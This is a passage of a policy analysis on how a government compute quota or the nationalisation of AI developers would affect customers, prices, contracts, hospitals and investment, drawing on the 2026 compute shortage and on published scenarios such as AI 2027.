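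The estimate by Demirer and colleagues is the better guide, but part of the response it measures may be customers switching to rival models. A quota on every provider would leave those rivals short of compute too, so the price rise could well exceed 25%.

### Queues and refusals

If prices stay fixed, customers may have to wait longer instead. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one system handles them in turn. The average time a request spends in the system, including processing, is:

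average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − demand)

With a serving capacity of 1 and demand of 0.7, a request takes an average of 3.3 units of time from arrival to completion, where one unit is the average time needed to process a request at full capacity. Cutting capacity to 0.8 raises the average to 10 units, because the margin between capacity and demand shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. If the whole quota is taken from serving capacity, capacity falls to 0.6, which is less than demand, so the queue keeps growing.

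A large service would have shorter delays than this at the same load, because a new request can go to whichever of its thousands of machines is free. Its main problem would come at busy times of day, when demand might exceed the remaining capacity for hours.

Providers seldom let such a queue form. People stop waiting for a chatbot, and software often resends requests that time out, which adds to the load. A provider can protect most customers by refusing some requests. To keep the average at 3.3 units after capacity is cut to 0.8, it would have to turn away 29% of requests, reducing accepted demand from 0.7 to 0.5. It could also move customers to a smaller model. If that model needs half as much compute, moving 40% of requests to it reduces the compute needed by a fifth.

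### How developers divide their compute

The even split in the example resembles OpenAI's in 2025. In 2024, roughly a third of OpenAI's compute spending went to inference and the rest to training and research. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, lists $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute that year.

Anthropic splits its compute spending less evenly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses the company's prospectus. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access took at most another 7%, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The shares of machines may differ from these shares of spending.

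If a developer with 100,000 accelerators divided them this way, about 34,000 would serve paying and free users. The developer could then meet a quota of up to 66% without taking any machines from those users. But if a 20% quota came entirely out of serving, only 14,000 of those machines would remain, a cut of 59%. A developer that uses a larger share of its machines for research can meet a larger quota without affecting customers, but if it protects its research, the same quota removes a larger share of its service.

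**Whether research would give way**

In the short term, a developer has a strong reason to protect its paying customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in those six months and earned $16.3 billion from them, or almost $7 for each dollar spent.

However, Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its available compute, and it still spends about two-thirds of its compute budget on work other than serving customers. A company that already limits sales to protect research might do the same under a quota. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research. Equal sharing may therefore be more realistic than either extreme.

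Cuts to research compute would fall mostly on experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the released models, made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer could therefore keep its next model on schedule for a while by cutting the experiments that later models depend on.

The rule gives no protection where a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, because those machines do no research that could be paused. Epoch AI estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

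**Idle machines**

The example assumes no idle machines. On average, about a sixth of the accelerators in the Meta research clusters described earlier were free, though not always the same ones. Commercial fleets probably have less spare capacity during a shortage.

Chips in a training run are occupied even when they run well below their theoretical speed, so the state could not take their unused capacity without stopping the job. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their theoretical speed in the main stage of training, and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

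### What companies did in the 2026 shortage

AI companies had to ration compute in spring 2026 without any government ordering them to. Demand had surged for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use far more compute than a chat does. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and probably more expensive compute elsewhere.

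Buying more compute was expensive. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that an hour on one of Nvidia's newest chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that by November the median advertised hourly price was $5.45 for the newest generation and $1.60 for the generation that includes the H100. At those prices, renting the 20,000 accelerators in the example for 90 days would cost $235 million for the newest generation or $69 million for the older one.

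The developers mostly limited usage:

- **Anthropic** first tried to move demand to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the off-peak allowance on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). On 26 March it made free users' and individual subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during weekday peaks, as reported in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). About 7% of users would now reach limits they would not have reached before. On the largest individual plan the figure was only about 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).
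- **GitHub**, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, stopped accepting new subscribers to its student plan and two paid plans in April, while its free plan stayed open (GitHub (2026)). It also removed the most capable Claude models from the cheaper paid plan. Users who reached a session limit had to wait, and those who reached a weekly limit could continue only if GitHub chose the model for them. GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced a gradual return in June.
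- **OpenAI** closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that all the frontier companies were short of processing power for both research and commercial work. OpenAI's finance chief said the shortage was also forcing it to shelve other projects.

Some of the loss was unplanned. The service that connects other companies' software to Claude was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. The 99.99% standard of established cloud providers would allow 13 minutes. The founder of Retool, a software platform, preferred Claude but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

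These measures show which uses companies protect when they can choose. They are less useful for predicting how much harm a quota would do, because the shortage built up over months, whereas a quota could remove a fifth of the machines in a day.

### Who loses first

Cutting off free users, an obvious target because they bring in no revenue, would not free enough machines to meet a 20% quota. On Anthropic's figures, free access would occupy at most about 7,000 of 100,000 accelerators, roughly a third of the 20,000 required. Free users also do not always lose access first. GitHub kept its free plan open, though the plan probably allowed too little use for closing it to save much.

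Small firms have less bargaining power. During the shortage, CoreWeave began requiring smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. Anthropic has about 250 customers that spend at least $10 million a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue and that many large clients have no long-term contract. Those large clients could leave quickly, so under a quota Anthropic would have good reason to limit smaller accounts first.

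Foreign customers face the most risk when an order distinguishes between nationalities. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone, according to Fortune (2026), although its less powerful models stayed available.

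Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries complained about the sudden loss of access. Legion LegalTech, a small American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. By September Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1.

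The order took no compute from Anthropic, so it was not a quota. But it shows that a restriction on foreigners can also cut off American customers if the provider cannot quickly separate the two groups. A quota on machines in the United States might instead leave foreign customers unaffected at first, if their requests run in datacentres abroad.

Customers with reserved capacity are usually safest in an ordinary shortage, but a state order can override their reservations. They often hold the large, connected blocks of accelerators that a ministry would need for a big training run, so they could be among the first to lose machines.

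### Contracts and refunds

Cloud contracts normally include a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot perform because of events outside its control, often including government orders. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, similarly excuses a seller of goods who fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order. The seller must notify its customers and divide what it has left among them fairly and reasonably. Rented compute is a service, so a court could apply this rule only by analogy.

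Even if a supplier is excused for late delivery, the customer may still have to pay. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum sums whether or not it uses the compute, and can normally end the contracts only after a serious breach that the supplier fails to correct. These minimums clearly apply if Anthropic chooses to leave machines idle, but it is less clear that they apply if the state has taken them. Anthropic's contract with Nscale, another cloud company, is safer in this respect because Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

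Subscribers can expect less compensation. When GitHub restricted Copilot, it let users on the two main paid plans cancel before 20 May. It refunded monthly subscribers for the current month and annual subscribers for the unused period. Such refunds do not compensate customers for work they could not do.

In its complaint, Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion sued the government and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Cancelling the order may be more useful than a refund to a company that needs the service back.

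### Hospitals and other essential users

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides demand into four tiers. Independent developers react strongly to price, consumer services moderately and business software little. Uses that need constant real-time service, such as medical diagnosis, hardly react at all. The ranking is theoretical, not measured. It suggests that essential users would keep paying after others had stopped, and that shortages will cause wider price swings as essential users' share of demand grows.

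Rationing by price would therefore keep a hospital connected if it could afford the bill. Usage limits might cut it off, because many hospitals would buy AI through a software company. The developer sees only the software company's account and may not know that a hospital depends on it.

**Example: a hospital with one supplier**

A hospital pays a software company $30,000 a month for a tool that summarises patient records using one frontier model. Under a quota, the model's developer cuts the software company's usage limits, and the tool is unavailable for ten days. The hospital gets back a third of the monthly fee, or $10,000, but spends $60,000 on overtime for staff to write the summaries by hand. It has no contract with the developer, so it probably bears the remaining $50,000 itself.

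The patients who lost their eye drug in 2020–21 were also several steps away from the order that caused the shortage. A government could exempt essential users from a compute quota, as the US electricity orders exempted hospital generators, but software companies would have to register before the emergency which of their accounts serve hospitals.

### Switching to open models or foreign clouds

Customers could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. But Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open ones. OpenRouter covers just under 1% of the market, but its customers evidently have reasons other than price for staying with closed models.

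Switching is easiest for companies that have prepared for it. *Demand for LLMs (2025)* says that developers on OpenRouter can name a fallback model in case their first choice is unavailable. Demirer and colleagues report that more firms now use several models, but that most still concentrate on one. A firm that had tested its product with only one model would need time to check that another gave acceptable results.

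Open models also need accelerators. If the quota covers only the leading developers, customers can run open models on the rest of the world's compute, which is probably more than half of the total. If it covers every American datacentre, customers would have to look for compute abroad. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so a 20% quota would displace work that uses about 14% of the world's compute. All countries other than the United States and China have about 18% between them, and much of that is presumably in use already, so foreign clouds could replace only part of the loss.

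### How long the quota lasts

If research absorbs the whole quota in the original example, customers notice nothing at first. The developer loses 40% of its research machines, so over 90 days it loses the equivalent of 36 days of research. Under a one-week quota, it would lose about three days. Under a permanent quota, customers would eventually notice that the developer's products were improving more slowly than those of exempt competitors.

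The example also assumes that no new machines arrive, which is unrealistic over a long period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If suppliers kept building at that rate, a developer under a 20% quota would have as much compute for its own use as it had in total 59 days earlier. Customers could still face shortages, because their demand would be growing too.

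A quota's effect also depends on how predictable it is. If the state used its machines every night from midnight to six, providers could shift work to other hours, much as Anthropic did with its off-peak allowances. But if officials could claim the same machines at an hour's notice, providers would have to sell them as interruptible capacity or leave them idle.

### The effect on investment

An open-ended quota can reduce investment even if it is small. Suppose a proposed datacentre would earn 100 units of revenue a year for five years, and its investors need 490 units in total to cover all costs and a normal return. That leaves a surplus of 10. Suppose also that the state pays half the market price for the machines it uses, which is harsher than the US rules on rated orders. Leaving aside interest, the quotas would have these effects:

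| Quota | Revenue lost over five years | Would investors build? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for 90 days, once | 6.2 | Yes |
| 5% with no end date | 12.5 | No |
| 5%, with a one-in-five chance of 30% from the second year | 22.5 | No |
| 50% for 90 days, every year | 30.8 | No |

Over five years, a permanent quota of 2.5% would cost about as much as a single 90-day quota of 50%. This holds whatever discount the state demands, as long as both quotas carry the same one. The fourth row shows that a short quota deters investors less only if they believe it will not recur. A government that had already extended one emergency order might struggle to convince them of that.

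A quota might even encourage investment. If the state promised to pay the full market price for a fixed share of a datacentre's compute over five years, lenders might prefer it to an AI company because it would be a more reliable customer. Anthropic's bonds, for example, are one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Higher prices for the remaining compute would also reward companies for building more, provided that the new machines were exempt or the quota covered a fixed number of existing ones.

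The effect would take time to appear. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12–18 months ahead, and most of its large contracts do not let it cancel at will. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026. Companies would probably continue projects already under contract but not sign new contracts, so the resulting shortage could begin after the emergency ended. Bank of America's analysts already expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

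No government has imposed a quota like this, so these investment effects remain a prediction. If one did, researchers could test this prediction by comparing borrowing costs, new long-term rental contracts and applications for grid connections at companies just above and just below the quota's size threshold. The companies would have to face the same emergency, because a war or cyberattack could reduce investment by itself. The prediction would be wrong if investment fell more after a large quota with a firm end date than after a small open-ended one on similar payment terms.

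## Scenarios, forecasts and the case for and against nationalisation

In public debate about state control of AI, people often conflate the claim that the state should own frontier AI with the claim that it should be able to requisition compute in a crisis. The difference matters to customers because a requisition takes some of the machines temporarily, whereas a state that owns them permanently can decide whether to serve the public at all. The best-known scenarios mostly fall between requisition and permanent ownership.

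### The main scenarios and events since

**A government project (2024)**

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost all mental work. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI to alarm officials, after which the leading companies would merge "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

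Aschenbrenner doesn't think "literal nationalization" is necessary. He describes a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. This would still count as government control under the tests used here, because the government would decide what work is done. Customers would come second, since he wants the project to "use every GPU we can find". He expects private companies to develop civilian products once the danger has passed, but gives no date.

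By late 2026 the companies had not merged, but they had signed a voluntary accord with the President, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. The prediction still has up to two years to come true.

Cost would be an obstacle to nationalisation. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US output at their peaks, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single private datacentre programme. A government project of that size would therefore not dominate the industry unless it also took over private compute.

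**A Manhattan Project with priority ratings (2024)**

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put this first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. The programme would use long-term contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The recommendation gives no budget and does not settle who would own the resulting system.

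Under current rules, a rating applies to an individual order, not a type of product, so the effect would depend on how many orders received one. If the Defense Department gave DX ratings to most of the AI industry's orders, the ratings would do little to determine which orders were filled first, as happened with steel in 1942. Congress is not known to have created the programme.

**Soft nationalisation (2024)**

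Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the US government was unlikely to nationalise AI companies in a single takeover. They expected it to add controls as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. The possible measures they listed include reporting duties, caps on compute, limits on who can be a customer, and a complete buyout. They also noted that several of the companies were worth over $1 trillion each and had built AI into the rest of their business.

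This model fits events best so far. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models but created a voluntary 30-day period for the government to test them before release. The order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models that month closely resembles one of the customer limits that Cheng and Katzke list. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* repeats Fortune's description of the earlier threat against Anthropic as "a sort of soft nationalization".

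But the model is hard to disprove. If a contract, a reporting duty and a buyout are all steps on the same path, almost anything a government does will seem to confirm it.

The Cairo Review sets out a more specific sequence. The government first gains information about models and compute, then makes some releases conditional on its permission, and then directs capacity and takes priority access to hardware and power. A compute quota belongs to that last stage. Four events could speed up the process:

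- a model with plainly dangerous abilities
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The article expects China to steer its companies through licensing, procurement and state-built compute before it seizes any of them.

**AI 2027 (2025)**

The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, published AI 2027 in 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research during 2027. Early in the story, advisers from the technology industry persuade the President not to nationalise the company. By August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to take the datacentres of OpenBrain's weaker rivals under the DPA and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In one of the two endings,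 the government combines the leading projects.

The effect on other users would be severe. In the scenario, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute, and those other than OpenBrain hold 50%. A transfer of 30 percentage points would take 60% of these other companies' compute, three times the quota in the earlier calculations. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the other leading AI developers probably don't have that much compute between them, so the government would also have to take machines that rank posts, show advertisements or serve smaller firms.

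The legal basis is doubtful too. The DPA's general requisition power lapsed in 1953, and no court appears to have considered an allocation order that hands one company's datacentres to a competitor.

Most of the scenario's events take place in 2027, so it is too early to judge them. The group behind it now leans away from a merger. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

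**A scenario with a quota**

Few scenarios include a compute quota. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a work of fiction posted on an internet forum, China invades Taiwan and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The US President then limits the percentage of chips that the AI developer OpenBrain may use, to "leave room for essential non-AI functions". A real government might impose a similar quota if a chip shortage threatened the supply of phones, cars or hospital equipment.

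### Arguments for state command

**Security.** Model weights can be copied like any other file, and whoever steals them has the model, whatever safety rules its developer followed. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He argues that only the state can vet and monitor staff strictly enough and defend the datacentres, and that this is reason enough for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

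The government could impose strict security on AI companies without nationalising them, as it already does with private defence contractors. In the AI 2027 scenario, the government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team while the company stays private. Nor does state control guarantee security, as Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs showed when they stole bomb designs from the Manhattan Project.

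**Wartime need.** If a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, a government cannot let a supplier refuse to help or put other customers first. This is a strong reason for the government to have power over compute, but a weaker reason to own it, because the government can use priority orders to get machines within hours if the operators cooperate, and return them afterwards. The Defense Department also replaced Anthropic with willing competitors in 2026, which it could not have done if the government had merged the companies into one project.

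Merging AI companies into a single project could end a race in which a company that pauses to check its model's safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, and that separate companies would struggle to agree to do so. This is probably the best argument for a merger, since a temporary requisition would leave the companies competing.

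However, a merger would end only the race between American companies. It could intensify the race with China because, as The Cairo Review warns, each government may see the other's growing control over AI companies as military preparation. A law that applied the same limits to every company could also slow the domestic race without changing who owns the companies.

**Power to halt a dangerous system.** Officials may have only days to act on ambiguous test results, while a regulator might take years to write a safety standard. A state that owns the project can stop a training run without waiting for a court. But the government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline in June 2026 without owning Anthropic. A state owner may also have reasons to continue. In AI 2027, the company leaders and defence officials who decide whether to slow down would lose power if they did. A state that owns the project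 is in the same position, and there may be no outside regulator left to overrule it.

One argument for nationalisation is public accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to letting a businessman command nuclear weapons, and he trusts courts, elections and military tradition more than the special governance structures of AI companies.

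His own precedent, the Manhattan Project, weakens the argument because neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about it. He suggests the Senate confirm the officials in charge this time. Accountability would depend on such rules, since a secret state project may be harder to question than a listed company.

### Arguments against

**Loss of talent and innovation.** jhallard adds a financial argument to the warning about resignations described earlier. AI developers sign large compute contracts expecting to raise more money later. If investors fear state intervention, a developer's value falls and it may struggle to pay. The government then has to guarantee the contracts to protect the wider economy, asks for board seats in return, and could become the main backer of a company it had only wanted to influence.

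Anthropic's successful share sale is evidence against a loss of confidence, but it took place while the broadest measures were blocked. Such a loss is more likely if the government wins.

**Concentration of power in one executive.** A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many soldiers and officials to obey. AI systems that replaced them would remove this check. AI 2027 warns that a small group in control of superintelligence could stay in power without the support of the law, the public or its former allies. In the ending where the government merges the projects, a committee of officials and company leaders gains this control and happens to use it well.

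Supporters of a state project can reply that a private chief executive might gain the same power with fewer legal limits. That is a reason to divide control of state and private projects alike. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government centralises development and proposes seven features to reduce the risks.

**Retaliation by allies.** The countries that supply lithography machines, memory and chips could restrict exports if an American takeover cut off their businesses. Foreign customers could also leave. The Cairo Review expects unpredictable American intervention to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because Washington cannot withdraw them. Aschenbrenner proposes bringing Britain, Japan, South Korea and others into the project and sharing the benefits more widely. Those countries would probably want guaranteed access in return, which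 would leave the US government less free to reserve compute for itself.

One argument against nationalisation is that the government would manage it poorly. Even Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy. He recalls that Enrico Fermi, whose experiments led to the first nuclear reactor, waited months for his first research funding and received only $6,000. He could reply that the state later paid for the Manhattan Project's plants and private contractors ran them successfully. Datacentres could be run the same way, but that would not settle which products to keep or what to charge, and ministers would face political pressure over both.

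A national project could meet its goals and still leave a hospital or software company without the model it relies on. Aschenbrenner says the task in this period will not be "to build cool products". He answers worries about civilian use by pointing to Boeing, which built military bombers and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But a product several years away would do little for a business that needs its AI supplier today. Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent, since American companies could not own commercial reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

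### Ownership or requisition

The table lists separate judgements about a permanent takeover and about a requisition with a fixed end date.

| Argument | Bearing on state ownership | Bearing on crisis requisition |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Some support, though security rules may be enough | Almost none |
| Wartime need | Weak support | Strong support |
| Ending a race between firms | Strong support within one country | Almost none |
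| Halting a dangerous system | Weak support | Some support, though a power to stop work is enough |
| Public accountability | Some support, if the legislature can oversee the project | Weak support |
| Loss of talent | Strong objection | Weak objection if the takeover is short |
| Concentration of power | Strong objection | Depends on the size and length of the requisition |
| Retaliation by allies | Strong objection | Strong only if foreign customers lose service |
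| Poor management | Strong objection | Weak objection if the owner keeps running the site |
| Damage to users | Depends on whether the state keeps serving them | Strong if the machines come from live services |

Wartime need is the clearest argument for requisition, but it is also where state ownership adds least. The case for state ownership of AI therefore has to rest mainly on the race between firms, on security and on accountability, none of which depends on a shortage of compute.

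### What executives and politicians said in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions on X the weekend after the government banned Anthropic. Futurism quotes him as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he did not think this very likely on the current path. Semafor reports that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, but that he also called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

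Altman had a Pentagon contract to defend, which OpenAI had signed only hours after the ban (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he raised the idea in June of OpenAI giving the government some of its shares, and senior officials had reportedly discussed stakes in several AI companies. A small gift of shares would cost OpenAI something, but it might also give the government a reason to protect the company.

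Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would bring about nationalisation if they took white-collar jobs and refused to work with the military. Elon Musk replied "Good point", according to Futurism. In September, Karp claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in state intervention because they want the state to take over their legal liabilities, for example for copyright infringement (Il Foglio, *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare*, 2026).

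Palantir sells to the military and has built Claude into its systems, so it benefits when AI developers accept military terms. Karp's remarks are better evidence of the pressure on those developers than of the government's plans. His book calls for partnership between the state and the software industry.

**Senator Bernie Sanders** has made the most legally detailed proposal, a bill to give the US Treasury half the shares of large AI companies. He presents ownership as a way to share the profits and slow AI down, not as a source of compute in an emergency. The issue also suits his long campaign against concentrated private wealth, whether or not the bill passes. A draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review treats as contingency planning.

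**Italy's Five Star Movement** included "state-run artificial intelligence" as point 14 of its programme, to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio objects that the proposal confuses state-built AI with keeping Italian data under Italian control, which a private Italian or European company could also do. The movement is in opposition, so it does not have to fund the promise yet. Italy has no leading AI developer to nationalise, so the policy would probably mean building or buying a public system.

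### Exercises and forecasts

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote AI 2027. Players in a tabletop exercise act as governments and companies and respond to each other's decisions as a crisis develops. The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a similar game about competition in AI, had run 43 sessions by 2024.

These games can expose gaps in a plan, such as two ministries claiming the same datacentre. They cannot show how likely nationalisation is, because the designers choose the crisis and the available moves, and players who seize a company face no real shareholders, voters or judges.

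A survey question about whether the government should "control" AI in an emergency could attract support both from people who want a 90-day quota and from people who want permanent ownership. No large survey appears to have included separate questions on the two.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, at least produce a number. It means little if few people are trading. Some markets use a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which the cost of raising the probability from *p* to *q* is:

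cost = b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Here *b* measures how much money the market can absorb before its price moves. If *b* is $100, one person can raise the market's probability of nationalisation from 5% to 15% by spending about $11.

Prediction market prices that are too high can last for years. If a market puts the chance of nationalisation by the end of 2030 at 5%, a trader who thinks the true figure is 1% can buy "no" for 95 cents and probably receive $1 four years later. That is a return of about 1.3% a year, so the trader may prefer a savings account. The price also depends on how the market defines nationalisation, which might or might not include a 10% shareholding.

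### Designs that stop short of ownership

A government could prepare for a crisis without owning the companies or waiting to requisition their machines.

Under a **standby contract**, a provider agrees to hand over a fixed number of accelerators at short notice, and the state pays a yearly fee for this right. The US military has a similar arrangement with airlines called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and in return can compete for peacetime military business. The government has activated the fleet three times, most recently in August 2021, when six airlines supplied 18 aircraft for the evacuation from Afghanistan.

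The provider can rent the machines to other customers until the state calls for them. Those customers pay less because they know they may lose the machines.

With paid reserve capacity, the state rents machines continuously and keeps them free for an emergency. The machines are available immediately, but other customers cannot use them, and most of the money pays for idle chips.

**Example: two ways to prepare 20,000 accelerators**

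A ministry wants the option to use 20,000 accelerators for 90 days. The normal price is $2 per accelerator-hour. Under a standby contract, the ministry pays a yearly fee, which covers the discount the provider gives its other customers, plus the normal price for the hours it uses.

| Arrangement | Cost in a year without an emergency | Cost in a year with one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid reserve, kept idle | $350 million | $350 million |
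| Standby, customers receive a 15% discount | $53 million | $139 million |
| Standby, customers receive a 60% discount | $210 million | $297 million |

The 60% discount is the low end of what cloud companies already offer on capacity they can take back within seconds. If the ministry promised a week's notice and rarely took capacity back, customers would probably accept a smaller discount. A cyberattack might not allow a week's notice, so the ministry could keep a small paid reserve for the first few days and use standby contracts for the rest.

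**A state-owned cluster.** A government could build its own datacentre for defence and emergency work, as the 2025 Action Plan recommends for the military. Commercial customers would then keep their computing capacity in a crisis, although the government would compete with them for chips during construction. The cluster would also need new chips regularly to keep up with commercial datacentres.

The state would need models to run there. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with open weights can run a model without depending on a supplier's policies. That advantage is real, but his claim that open models have caught up with the frontier is disputed. He notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China, and jhallard put Chinese developers about seven months behind American ones in early 2026. Models that far behind may be good enough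 for many emergency jobs, though perhaps not for defence against the newest cyberattacks.

A sunset clause ends an emergency power automatically on a fixed date. To reassure investors that the power would not simply be renewed, the law could require a new vote for each extension. It could also require the government to pay more for the machines each time, which would give officials a reason to return them.

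**Legislative approval before allocation.** Requiring a legislature to vote before the government allocates compute would limit the power of a single leader, allow public debate and probably give customers some warning. The vote could take too long in an emergency, but a legislature could solve this by approving a small quota beforehand, for example up to 10% of each large provider's machines for 14 days, and requiring a vote for anything larger or longer. The United States would need new legislation to impose this requirement, because the President can already allocate compute without such a vote.

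Advance approval would also let the legislature require providers to give up idle and research machines before those serving customers. Cloud companies that only rent out machines would need a different rule, because they have no research of their own to pause.
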